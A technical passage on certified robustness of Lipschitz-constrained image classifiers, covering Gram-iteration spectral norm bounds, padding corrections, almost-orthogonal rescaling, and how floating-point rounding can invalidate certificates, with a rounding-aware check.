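Even when a formula gives a valid upper bound, computing it by power iteration can produce a value that is too low. Singla and Feizi's bound for convolutions uses the smallest of four matrix norms. Delattre and colleagues computed those norms by power iteration for the image classifier ResNet18, and for one layer the bound came out as 2.03. Power iteration on the convolution itself gave 2.05, which is also an estimate from below, so the true norm must be greater than 2.03.

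The Björck iteration can tolerate such an error because an order-1 step brings the norm back to 1 or below, but a certificate that uses the estimate directly has no such correction.

### Gram iteration step by step

Gram iteration starts with A₀ = M and repeatedly computes

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁.

Each step squares all the singular values, so the spectral norm of Aₙ is ‖M‖₂ raised to the power 2ⁿ. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking the root gives

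‖M‖₂ ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

This holds for every n, so the program can stop at any step and still have an upper bound. The table shows the bounds for the matrix with rows (0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3), whose norm is 1.1. The second row of each Aₙ is the first row reversed.

| n | First row of Aₙ | ‖Aₙ‖_F | Bound on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3000, 0.8000) | 1.2083 | 1.2083 |
| 1 | (0.7300, 0.4800) | 1.2356 | 1.1116 |
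| 2 | (0.7633, 0.7008) | 1.4654 | 1.10025 |
| 3 | (1.0737, 1.0698) | 2.1436 | 1.1000002 |

In terms of the singular values σᵢ of M, the bound is

(Σ σᵢ^(2ⁿ⁺¹))^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹).

As n grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum. If it is strictly larger than the others, the error roughly squares at each step, as in the example.

Repeated squaring can make the matrix entries too large or too small for the number format. For example, squaring a singular value of 1.1 ten times in a row gives about 10⁴², which exceeds the float32 limit of about 3·10³⁸. Delattre and colleagues therefore divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm before the next product and undo these divisions at the end. If the program does not undo them, the result is no longer an upper bound.

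Orthogonal matrices are the hardest case. Their N singular values are all 1, so the bound is N^(1/2ⁿ⁺¹), and its excess over 1 only halves at each step. Delattre and colleagues prove this slower rate for any matrix whose two largest singular values are equal. The next table gives the result for an exactly orthogonal 512 × 512 matrix, with 30 such layers and a radius of 36/255 when K = 1.

| Gram steps | Bound on the norm | K for 30 layers | Guaranteed radius |
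|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.102 | 18.6 | 1.9/255 |
| 10 | 1.0031 | 1.096 | 32.9/255 |
| 12 | 1.00076 | 1.023 | 35.2/255 |
| 15 | 1.000095 | 1.003 | 35.9/255 |
| 20 | 1.000003 | 1.0001 | 35.997/255 |

Twelve steps are nearly exact for the random matrices above, but they reduce the certified radius by 2% for thirty perfectly orthogonal layers. A certifier for orthogonal networks needs about 20 steps, or a bound that uses the small residual.

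### Bounds for convolutions

For a convolution with circular padding, the program runs Gram iteration on the small matrix at each frequency and takes the largest result. Graphics processors can handle all the frequencies in parallel. Delattre and colleagues took 0.26 seconds to do this for all the layers of ResNet152, compared with 725 seconds to compute exact singular values.

Their comparison also gives an idea of how looseness in the bounds accumulates over a deep network. They divided each method's bound for the whole network by a reference value from power iteration. For ResNet152, Gram iteration and the exact singular values for circular padding both gave a ratio of 1.92, while Singla and Feizi's formula gave about 84,000.

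However, these networks use zero padding, and a bound for circular padding on the same image size can be too low. For one 3 × 3 layer of ResNet18, Delattre and colleagues report 4.39 from Gram iteration and 4.41 from the zero-padding reference, although they describe their values as always above the reference. The reference is an estimate from below, so 4.39 is not a valid upper bound for that layer with zero padding.

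Running the iteration at the frequencies of a slightly larger grid removes the problem, because the zero-padded layer is equivalent to padding the input with zeros to fill that grid, applying the circular layer, and cropping the output. For a 3 × 3 kernel, one extra row and one extra column are enough, since opposite edges of the image can share them through the wraparound.

Large images have many frequencies, and Delattre and colleagues suggest checking a smaller n₀ × n₀ grid and multiplying the result by a correction factor. The factor they print is 2⌊k/2⌋/n₀ for kernel width k. For a 3 × 3 kernel and n₀ = 32 this equals 0.06, which would shrink the bound, so the printed formula cannot be right. An inequality of Marcel Riesz for trigonometric polynomials gives a valid factor:

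1/cos²(π(k − 1)/(2n₀)).

This is 1.0097 for the same kernel and grid, and 1.0024 for n₀ = 64. The corrected bound holds at every frequency, so it covers all image sizes and zero padding. But an extra 1% per layer would multiply K by 1.34 over 30 layers of a deep orthogonal network, so the larger canvas is the better choice for small images.

Two papers from 2024 address padding. Describing the Orthogonium library, Boissin and colleagues credit Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen's *Spectral norm of convolutional layers with circular and zero paddings* with an efficient, certifiable upper bound for different types of padding. They also cite Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba's *Tight and efficient upper bound on spectral norm of convolutional layers* for supporting non-circular padding. Murray, whose certifier handles only fully connected layers, names both papers as possible sources of the norm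 bounds needed to extend it to zero-padded convolutions.

### Rounding inside the bound

Gram iteration gives an upper bound in exact arithmetic, but a program that rounds its products could return a number slightly below the true norm. Tobler, Syeda and Murray avoid this by computing with exact fractions. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. They rejected power iteration because it could not satisfy that specification.

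Computing with exact fractions is slow because each squaring doubles the number of digits. Twelve steps from float32 weights would need about 100,000 binary digits per entry. The certifier therefore shortens the entries after each step and adds the resulting error to the bound. Even so, computing the norms of the CIFAR-10 model took tens of hours.

Murray runs the expensive matrix products in float64 and keeps exact fractions for most of the remaining arithmetic. One step from a matrix A works as follows:

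1. Compute N, the rounded value of AᵀA, along with a bound ξ on its rounding error, so that ‖N − AᵀA‖_F ≤ ξ.
2. Choose c ≥ ‖N‖_F, divide N by c and round the result to float64. Call the new matrix A′ and bound the rounding error ‖N/c − A′‖_F by a number t.
3. Store c and δ = t + ξ/c.

The triangle inequality then gives

‖A‖₂² = ‖AᵀA‖₂ ≤ c(‖A′‖₂ + t) + ξ = c(‖A′‖₂ + δ).

After the last step, the program bounds the final matrix by its Frobenius norm. It then works backwards through the stored numbers, replacing the current bound s with √(c(s + δ)) and rounding every square root up, so the result can never be below the true norm.

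The error ξ is roughly the number of rows times u times ‖A‖_F², which is small because u is only 1.1·10⁻¹⁶ in float64. For an orthogonal 512 × 512 matrix, tracking the errors raises the final bound by only about 3·10⁻¹¹.

Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 model with twelve steps took 19.5 seconds on a laptop. On the three image models that Tobler, Syeda and Murray used, the bound for each layer was within a relative difference of 3.5·10⁻¹¹ of the bound computed with exact fractions. Part of the speedup comes from using the smaller of MᵀM and MMᵀ. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 model is 512 × 3072, so the program can square 512 × 512 matrices instead of 3072 × 3072 ones, which cuts the time for that layer from minutes to seconds.

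The Frobenius norm and a similar bound would be faster still to compute, but Murray found that they overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all the layers, this multiplied K by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, which would leave no certificates.

Murray's proof, checked with the theorem prover Rocq, covers the algorithm but not the Python program that implements it, so a user must trust that the program follows the algorithm. Dafny, by contrast, checks the slower certifier's code. The Python program checks that every float64 result is finite and issues no certificate otherwise.

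### Using the residual of a nearly orthogonal matrix

For a nearly orthogonal matrix W, computing the single product WᵀW gives a tighter bound on the spectral norm than twelve steps of Gram iteration. The residual E = WᵀW − I satisfies ‖W‖₂² ≤ 1 + ‖E‖_F, so dividing W by √(1 + ‖E‖_F) brings its norm to 1 or below in exact arithmetic. Alternatively, the certifier can leave W unchanged and include the factor √(1 + ‖E‖_F) in K.

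To make this rigorous, the program computes E in float64 and adds a bound ρ on the rounding error of WᵀW:

‖W‖₂ ≤ √(1 + ‖E‖_F + ρ).

Murray's bound for a rounded product gives ρ, which is roughly the number of rows times u times ‖W‖_F². For a 1024 × 1024 orthogonal matrix, ρ is about 1.2·10⁻¹⁰ in float64 and 0.06 in float32. The float32 value would raise the bound on the norm to 1.03 even for an exactly orthogonal matrix, and would raise K to about 2.5 over 30 layers. The check therefore needs float64 even when the network uses float32 weights. The program must also round the Frobenius norm and the final square root upwards.

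A few Gram steps on E narrow the gap between its Frobenius and spectral norms. They work far better on E than on W, because their overestimation factor multiplies only the small residual, not the 1 in front of it.

The table compares these bounds for two 1024 × 1024 matrices. One is a float32 matrix with ‖E‖_F = 9·10⁻⁶, the value extrapolated earlier for a well-converged layer. The other is an orthogonal matrix converted to bfloat16. The figures assume random rounding errors.

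| Bound | Matrix products | float32: norm | float32: K for 30 layers | bfloat16: norm | bfloat16: K for 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical true value | – | 1.0000003 | 1.00001 | 1.0024 | 1.07 |
| Residual, ‖E‖_F | 1 | 1.0000045 | 1.00014 | 1.037 | 2.97 |
| Residual, then three Gram steps on E | 4 | 1.0000003 | 1.00001 | 1.0029 | 1.09 |
| Twelve Gram steps on W | 12 | 1.00085 | 1.026 | 1.0026 | 1.08 |

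One matrix product is enough for a float32 layer, since a bound of K = 1.00014 shortens a radius of 36/255 by only 0.005/255. For the bfloat16 matrix, the simple residual bound is too loose, but the extra Gram steps recover almost all of the radius it loses. No bound can restore the part of the radius lost in converting to bfloat16.

### Almost-orthogonal rescaling

Dividing the whole matrix by one number shrinks every direction to correct the worst one. Suppose a matrix has perpendicular columns, all of unit length except one that is 1% too long. Dividing the matrix by 1.01 reduces all the other singular values to about 0.99. Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale each column separately, so they would shorten only the long column and return an orthogonal matrix.

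For a parameter matrix P, let rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. AOL divides column i by √rᵢ. To prove that the result has a norm of at most 1, take any unit vector v and let wᵢ = vᵢ/√rᵢ. Multiplying the rescaled matrix by v gives Pw, and Prach and Lampert's row-sum inequality gives

‖Pw‖² = wᵀPᵀPw ≤ Σ rᵢwᵢ² = Σ vᵢ² = 1.

If a column is zero, rᵢ is zero too, and the method leaves that column at zero.

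If P has residual E, then rᵢ is at most 1 plus the sum of the absolute values in row i of E, so AOL leaves an exactly orthogonal matrix unchanged. For the float32 matrix in the table, AOL would divide a typical column by about 1.0000036, slightly less than the residual bound of 1.0000045. For the bfloat16 matrix, it would divide by about 1.03. The absolute values in a row of E sum to at most √n·‖E‖₂, so with 1,024 columns and ‖E‖₂ = 10⁻⁶, no column can shrink by more than 0.0016%.

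AOL needs one matrix product and no iteration, and it works during training without restricting the optimizer. For convolutions, it computes one divisor per input channel by convolving the kernel with itself, so the computation does not grow with image size.

AOL can shrink P more than necessary when P is far from orthogonal, because taking absolute values ignores cancellation. For example, let the three columns of P be unit vectors in the plane at −60°, 0° and 60°. The norm of P is 1.225, so dividing P by 1.225 would be enough, but every row of PᵀP has an absolute sum of 2, so AOL divides P by √2 ≈ 1.414.

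Orthogonium includes a multi-step version of AOL, which Boissin and colleagues relate to Gram iteration. One way to build such a version is to sum the absolute values in each row of (PᵀP)ᵐ, where m is a power of 2, and divide column i of P by the 2m-th root of the i-th sum. The bound still holds because taking m-th roots preserves the ordering of symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. In the example, the divisor falls to 1.316 for m = 2 and 1.270 for m = 4, and it approaches the true norm as m grows.

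Rounding affects AOL too. Its bound is exact when the columns are perpendicular, which leaves no margin for error in the computed divisor or the stored product. A float32 AOL layer that training has made nearly orthogonal can therefore have a spectral norm slightly above 1, so the certifier still has to bound the norm of the stored matrix.

### Why the last layer needs only row differences

The rule of Tsuzuku and colleagues replaces the last layer's norm with the distance between its weight rows for the winning class and its rival. It works because a prediction depends only on the gaps between scores. If z is the input to the last layer and wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows for two classes, the gap between their scores is

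(wᵢ − wⱼ) · z + a constant.

When z moves by a distance d, the gap changes by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖·d. If the earlier layers have bounds with product K′, the certificate needs, for every rival class j of the predicted class i,

margin > ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · K′ · ε.

The spectral norm of the whole last matrix can be misleading. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores equally, so the predictions, the margins and the differences between rows stay the same, but it can make the spectral norm arbitrarily large.

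A last layer with rows (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0) has spectral norm 1.65, so the general rule divides every margin by √2 · 1.65 = 2.34. The first row is only 0.63 from the second and 2 from the third. For K′ = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the general rule gives the first class a radius of 0.085 against either of the others, while the row-difference rule gives 0.32 against the second and 0.10 against the third. The row-difference rule never gives a smaller radius than the general rule, because ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm.

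This bound is also easier to make rigorous. Computing the length of a vector requires no iteration, only a sum of squares and one square root, which the program rounds up. Tobler, Syeda and Murray prove the step in Dafny from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With ten classes, there are only 45 pairs of rows to check.

### Errors in code and what tests can find

Correct bounds on the weights do not restore the guarantee if another part of the program is wrong. For example, no bound on a weight matrix would have revealed the missing factor in the HouseHolder activation. After Boissin and colleagues added the factor, the singular values of the activation's Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives) were within 10⁻⁵ of 1.

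Tobler, Syeda and Murray found other errors in GloRo's code besides the one that made its constants far too small. Its certification routine accepted any output whose scores were all equal. The margin is then zero, so a correct check would reject the input at every positive radius. They used gradient descent to find inputs with all-zero scores for models trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and GloRo certified these inputs at any radius. Rounding also turned the Lipschitz constants of models with very small weights into exactly zero, which made every positive margin look safe.

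Orthogonium's tests check for such mistakes by measuring singular values. For convolutions, the tests build the layer's full matrix on 8 × 8 images and compute its singular value decomposition. Small images make the decomposition practical. They also make padding errors easier to detect, because the kernel covers a large part of the image. The tests then compare the results with those of faster methods that also work at realistic sizes. The tests cover kernels of even and odd width, different numbers of channels, skipped pixels, and convolutions split into groups of channels. The library also rejects configurations in which an orthogonal layer is theoretically impossible.

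For activations, the tests compute the Jacobian at random inputs and require its norm to be at most 1.0001. For layers that combine a convolution with an activation, they measure the norm before and after ten training steps. Jacobian norms at sampled inputs can refute a claimed Lipschitz constant but cannot prove it, since the norm may be larger at an untested input.

Boissin and colleagues also attribute error to the small constants that programs add to avoid division by zero. Some of these constants are harmless. For example, one of Orthogonium's methods for fully connected layers factors WWᵀ + εI, where ε is a small positive number. This replaces each singular value σ with σ/√(σ² + ε), which is always below 1.

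Another discrepancy is that the proofs for skew orthogonal convolutions assume circular padding, while the original code uses zero padding. Boissin and colleagues say that the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine. For the original layer, which applies the filter repeatedly, we can determine it using the larger canvas. Zero padding keeps only the rows and columns of J that belong to the image. The smaller matrix is still skew-symmetric, so its exponential is exactly orthogonal. Its norm is no larger than that of J on the canvas, so the earlier limits on the truncated series apply, provided that the bound on ‖J‖₂ covers the canvas.

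If a program instead combines the powers into one stored kernel and applies it once with zero padding, the bound from the larger canvas still holds but the layer is generally no longer orthogonal, as with any zero-padded convolution.

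## Rounding error when the network runs

The proven norm bounds give a Lipschitz constant only for the network in real arithmetic. The program that classifies the images also rounds as it runs, which can make a certificate false even when every weight matrix is exactly orthogonal.

### Why a larger Lipschitz constant does not help

A layer with one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of 1 computes y = x + 1, and its Lipschitz constant in real arithmetic is exactly 1. In float32, the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so the program rounds any sum between them to one or the other. For x = 2⁻²⁴ the sum is exactly halfway, and the standard rule rounds it down to 1. For the next larger float32 input, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The two inputs are 2⁻⁴⁷ apart and their outputs are 2⁻²³ apart, which is about 17 million times as far.

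Because of jumps like this, no K works for rounded arithmetic on real-valued inputs. If the inputs are limited to a number format, which contains only finitely many numbers, some K does exist, but it is far too large to use. Dividing a radius of 36/255 by 17 million would reduce it to less than a hundred-millionth.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, observed such jumps in a trained image classifier. They changed one pixel by up to a millionth and plotted how far the scores moved. The input to every ReLU kept the same sign, so in real arithmetic the scores would have changed in proportion to the pixel, but the computed scores fluctuated irregularly.

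The errors also depend on how the program carries out the calculation. Jia and Rinard compared five implementations of convolution in PyTorch and found that their rounding errors usually differed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. If the program subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 1 in float32 too. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the real-arithmetic output correctly and still fail to bound the output of the deployed program. They also construct networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the operations.

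Most of this work concerns verifiers other than Lipschitz certifiers. Jia and Rinard found false certificates from MIPVerify, an exact verifier, and Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks with hidden triggers that fool such a verifier.

### How rounding inflates a computed radius

Rounding affects the certifier's own arithmetic as well as the network's. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, which appeared at a security workshop in 2024, tested whether an attacker can exploit this. Their simplest case is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of wᵀx + b. Its certified radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary,

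|wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖.

If the program rounds this number up, the claimed ball extends slightly beyond the boundary.

The attack moves x towards the decision boundary by the claimed radius. It then searches many nearby points for one that the classifier assigns to the other class, shifting each coordinate of the perturbation by at most two representable numbers. A ReLU network is linear within small regions, so the attack moves in small steps and recomputes the direction from the current region after each one.

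The program also rounds when it measures the length of the change, so Jin and colleagues counted successful attacks in two ways. Their weak threat model requires the rounded length to be within the claimed radius, while their strong one requires a guaranteed upper bound on the length to be within it.

| Certification method | Classifier | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
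| Exact formula | Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Exact formula | 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN | Network with one hidden unit | 2.6% | not tested |
| Mixed-integer programming | Network with positive hidden weights | 60.76% | not tested |
| Mixed-integer programming | Ordinary network | 15.83% | not tested |
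| Randomized smoothing | Small network for two digits | up to 21.11% | not tested |

For linear classifiers, most of the successes disappear when the attacker has to respect the true length. The weak-model rate levels off near 50% because the program rounds the radius up about half the time. The violations are also extremely small. In one example with pixel values from 0 to 255, the claimed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial change was 333.6087764918924 long.

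The other results are harder to attribute to a single cause. Mixed-integer solvers also use floating point, so their errors may come from the solver rather than the network. With randomized smoothing, the attack's highest success rate fell from 21.11% to 4.79% when the certifier used 10,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 100. Random sampling probably caused many of these failures. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their attack interacts with the failure probability that randomized smoothing allows.

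Subtracting a small constant from each radius does not reliably correct for rounding error. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with rounding errors of up to about 1,000 in the radius. The radius is above 10¹⁶, so the relative error is tiny, but the absolute error is far larger than any small constant a programmer would choose in advance.

They instead propose rounded interval arithmetic. The certifier replaces each number with an interval, rounds the lower ends down and the upper ends up, and reports the lower end of the final interval as the radius. When they applied this to the random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in both threat models. They did not test it on neural networks.

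Interval arithmetic makes the certifier's calculation safe, but the theorem of Jin and colleagues treats the network's computed output at x as exact. A certificate for the running program also needs a bound on the network's rounding errors at other inputs in the ball, which the theorem does not provide.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

A Lipschitz certifier usually underestimates the true radius, and the difference might be large enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this on the certifier of Tobler, Syeda and Murray, which adds no rounding errors of its own.

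Suppose the certifier certifies x at radius ε, but the running network assigns a different class to some x′ within that radius. Then the rounding errors at x and x′ must add up to more than the amount by which the margin of x exceeds the required threshold plus the amount by which the Lipschitz bound overestimates the fall in the margin between x and x′.

Murray first looked for points where both reserves are almost zero. The search starts from a test image, crosses the decision boundary with a known attack, and then repeatedly halves the distance back towards the image. It found 30 counterexamples for each of the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, and Murray checked every one in exact arithmetic. The radii were smaller in more precise formats, ranging from 4·10⁻⁴ to 9·10⁻³ in float16, from about 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶ in float32, and from 10⁻¹⁶ to 5·10⁻¹⁵ in float64.

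The certified points in these counterexamples still look like ordinary images, but a certificate at a radius of a millionth has no practical use. The search at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 found no false certificates in these naturally trained models. It started from the original test images and used only images with 8-bit pixel values.

An attacker who controls the weights can change this result without changing the Lipschitz constant. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model, then chose output biases that cancel it. In real arithmetic, the scores stay almost the same. In float32, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding the bias to a hidden value of 0.3 gives 1,000,000.3125. Multiplying these large numbers by the output weights causes further rounding errors, which remain when the biases cancel. The rounding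 errors in the scores grow by about six orders of magnitude.

| Model | Added bias | Radius | Refuted test certificates | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10⁶ | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3·10⁶ | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4·10⁶ | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower limits, because the search can miss counterexamples. The altered MNIST model still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the other two models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A user could not tell from the accuracy or the norms of the weight matrices that the certificates are unsafe.

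### A check that includes rounding

For the predicted class and each rival, let L be a bound on how fast the margin can change in real arithmetic. Murray's own certifier issues a certificate only if, for every rival,

margin − L·ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0.

The margin comes from the scores that the running network computes at x. E_x bounds the rounding error in this margin, and E_ball bounds the rounding error in the margin at any input within ε of x.

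The proof needs both E_x and E_ball because the Lipschitz bound applies only in real arithmetic. At x, the real margin is at least the computed margin minus E_x. Moving to another input x′ in the ball lowers the real margin by at most L·ε. At x′, the computed margin is at most E_ball below the real margin. So if the computed margin at x is greater than E_x + L·ε + E_ball, the running network predicts the same class at x′.

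To calculate these errors, Murray follows them through the network one layer at a time. A layer with n inputs computes each output as a sum of n products plus a bias. Each rounding has a relative error of at most u, and a product goes through at most n + 1 roundings before it becomes part of the output. Its relative error is therefore at most

κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1,

which is about (n + 1)u when this is small. For n = 512, κ is about 3·10⁻⁵ in float32.

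Positive and negative products may cancel in the sum, but their rounding errors need not. The bound therefore uses |W|, the matrix of the absolute values of the weights, whose spectral norm can be much larger than that of W. If the incoming vector has a length of at most r and an error of at most D, the new error is at most

(‖W‖₂ + κ‖|W|‖₂)·D + κ‖|W|‖₂·r + u‖b‖,

plus a tiny amount for products too close to zero for the relative error bound. The first term is the old error after it passes through the layer, and the rest is new error from this layer. The activation adds no error if it is 1-Lipschitz and the program computes it exactly, as it does with ReLU.

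The length bound for the next layer is ‖W‖₂·r + ‖b‖. The calculation starts with r = ‖x‖ for E_x and r = ‖x‖ + ε for E_ball. The initial error is zero in both cases, because the network receives an input that its format can represent exactly. In the output layer, the certifier adds the rounding errors of the two class scores, because they may not cancel.

The large biases in the altered models make r enormous, so the error terms exceed every margin. Murray's certifier issued no certificates for these models at the standard radii and also rejected all the counterexamples for the original models.

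The formula assumes that no result is too large for the number format. Before applying the error bound to each layer, the certifier uses the lengths and errors from the previous layer to prove that this holds. If it can't do so for every layer, it issues no certificate.

The bound on a sum of products holds for every order of addition, so it covers the differences in summation order that Szász and colleagues describe. It does not cover every way of computing a layer. For example, some graphics libraries compute convolutions with the Winograd algorithm, which combines inputs before multiplying them. Jia and Rinard note that this algorithm has larger errors than the libraries' other implementations. Murray's theory also leaves out fused operations and special low-precision hardware.

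### Using a float64 run to tighten the bound

The formula assumes that every rounding error in every layer is as harmful as possible, but real errors partly cancel. *Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) derives bounds on the error of a sum that hold with high probability, and finds that they are typically about 100 times tighter than the worst-case bound. A sound certificate cannot use these probabilistic bounds directly, because they can fail and because an attacker may choose the weights.

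Murray instead measures part of the error. The program runs the network at x in both float32 and float64 and measures the distance between the two outputs of the last hidden layer. That distance plus the worst-case error of the float64 run bounds the float32 error at x. The worst-case float64 error is so small that this bound is close to the actual float32 error, and using it makes E_x much smaller.

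A program cannot measure E_ball in the same way, because the ball contains far too many inputs. The float64 run can still tighten the length bounds used in the calculation. In each layer, the certifier takes the length measured at x and adds ε times the product of the layer norms so far, plus the small error of the float64 run. The sum bounds the length for every input in the ball, and is often much smaller than the bound obtained by multiplying ‖x‖ + ε by each layer norm in turn.

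### What the check costs

The next table gives certified accuracy in percent for float32 networks. The "Real arithmetic" column ignores rounding in the network. The second-to-last column uses the float64 run only for the error at x, and the last column also uses it for the length bounds.

| Model | ε | Real arithmetic | Worst-case errors | Measured error at x | Measured lengths too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
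| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.28 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 78.94 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 25.57 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS, width 1024 | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 59.98 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 74.97 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 69.74 | 70.06 |

HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. On most models the check lowers certified accuracy by 0.25 to 4 points, and the float64 run restores part of that. On CIFAR-10, assuming worst-case errors removes more than half of the certified accuracy, and using the measurements restores a little over half of the loss.

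Rounding lowers the share of certified images by 27.2 percentage points for CIFAR-10 but by only 1.16 for the 62-class EMNIST model. The two models have the same hidden layers, so the size of the network does not explain the difference. Murray attributes it to the norm of the input, ‖x‖, relative to the radius ε. Rounding errors grow with ‖x‖, while the Lipschitz term L·ε grows with ε. The ratio ‖x‖/ε is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the EMNIST model. On average, the rounding terms are 1.09 times as large as the Lipschitz term for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times as large for EMNIST.

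Width also has an effect, though a smaller one. Murray trained HIGGS networks with five hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons each. As the width increased, the share of inputs that lost their certificates rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With the float64 measurements, the share was at most 1.4 points.

Each check took at most about 16 milliseconds on a laptop, including the measurements. Murray also compared the certifier with ERAN, a public verifier that accounts for rounding by tracking bounds on each neuron. ERAN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% in real arithmetic to 3.00% in float32, even though Murray had modified it to undercount rounding error. ERAN also had an easier task, because it certified only a box inside the ball. ERAN adds a rounding term for each product in its analysis, and these terms compound through the layers, while Murray's check adds up one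 error bound for the whole layer.

The check certified exactly the same inputs in float64 as in real arithmetic on every model, but it certified no inputs in float16. The bound becomes useless as n·u approaches 1, and the certifier rejects any model with a layer where n·u is 1 or more. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, which gives n·u = 1.5 in float16.

### What changes for orthogonal networks

Murray tested only fully connected ReLU networks, and none of them had orthogonal layers. The theory is more general, but it assumes each activation acts on one number at a time. The MaxMin activation acts on pairs of numbers, so the published theorem does not cover the networks of Anil and colleagues or most later orthogonal designs.

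This gap looks easy to close. MaxMin only compares and rearranges numbers, so computing it introduces no rounding error. It is also 1-Lipschitz and maps the zero vector to itself. The layer-by-layer error bound appears to need only these properties, but nobody seems to have published or machine-checked the extended proof. Activations that multiply numbers, such as HouseHolder, would need an extra error term.

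The attack with large biases should also work with MaxMin. Adding the same constant to both inputs of MaxMin adds that constant to both outputs, so the biases would cancel exactly in real arithmetic. With ReLU the cancellation is only approximate, because the bias also activates neurons that were inactive.

It might seem that layers with norms near 1 would make the check cheaper, since they don't amplify rounding errors from earlier layers. This does keep the errors small in absolute terms, but it keeps L small as well. If the biases are small, Murray's formulas give roughly

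(E_x + E_ball)/(L·ε) ≈ 2 · (‖x‖/ε) · Σ κ · ‖|W|‖₂/‖W‖₂,

where the sum runs over the layers. Doubling the weights of one layer doubles both L and the error terms, so the ratio does not change. This approximation and the estimates below are inferences from the formulas, not results that Murray reports. For random matrices of the same sizes as those in the tested models, it gives 1.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.12 for the HIGGS network of width 512 and 0.07 for the 62-class EMNIST model. Murray's measured ratios are 1.09, 0.17 and 0.08.

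Orthogonality can increase the ratio of ‖|W|‖₂ to ‖W‖₂. The ratio is about 9 for a typical random 512 × 512 matrix and about 18 for a random orthogonal one, because the orthogonal matrix has a smaller norm relative to its entries. The maximum for any 512 × 512 matrix is √512, or about 23. Among orthogonal matrices, the ratio is much smaller only for those with most of their weight in a few entries, such as those that only reorder the inputs.

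The next table gives the estimated margin that each of two orthogonal CIFAR-10 networks would need for a certificate at 36/255. The estimates assume K = 1, float32, random orthogonal weights, small biases and an input of typical length.

| Network | Rounding terms divided by L·ε | Required margin without rounding | Required margin with worst-case rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, same layer sizes as Murray's CIFAR-10 model | 1.7 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
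| 30 convolutions, 3 × 3 with 64 channels | 8 | 0.20 | 1.8 |

In real arithmetic, a margin of 1.8 would be enough to certify a radius of about 330/255, more than nine times the radius in question. The worst-case check would therefore reject most of the certificates for a deep orthogonal network in float32, even though the actual rounding errors are probably far too small to change any of the corresponding predictions.

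Running the network in float64 at x would remove most of E_x and so roughly halve the rounding terms. Measuring the lengths would help less than it did for Murray's networks. Square orthogonal layers with MaxMin preserve lengths except for the effect of the biases, so the measured lengths would be close to the worst-case ones.

Some orthogonal designs also involve more rounding than a single matrix product per layer would. The original skew orthogonal convolution applies its filter up to eleven times in each layer, and LOT transforms its inputs to the frequency domain and back. Layers that add or average two branches round one more time when combining them. Murray expects each such addition to contribute one more term to the bound, but has not proved it.

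The current theory gives no certificate for low-precision networks such as LipNeXt, because in bfloat16 n·u reaches 1 with only 256 inputs. Many processors multiply low-precision numbers but add the products in float32, which makes the errors much smaller. Murray leaves analyzing this kind of arithmetic to future work.

Running the finished network in float64 avoids most of these difficulties but is slower. The unit roundoff is about 500 million times smaller than in float32, so the estimated rounding terms for the 30 convolutions fall from 8·L·ε to about 1.5·10⁻⁸·L·ε. The required margin is then practically the same as in real arithmetic. The certifier must take the margins from this float64 network, and the guarantee applies only if the deployed program also runs in float64.
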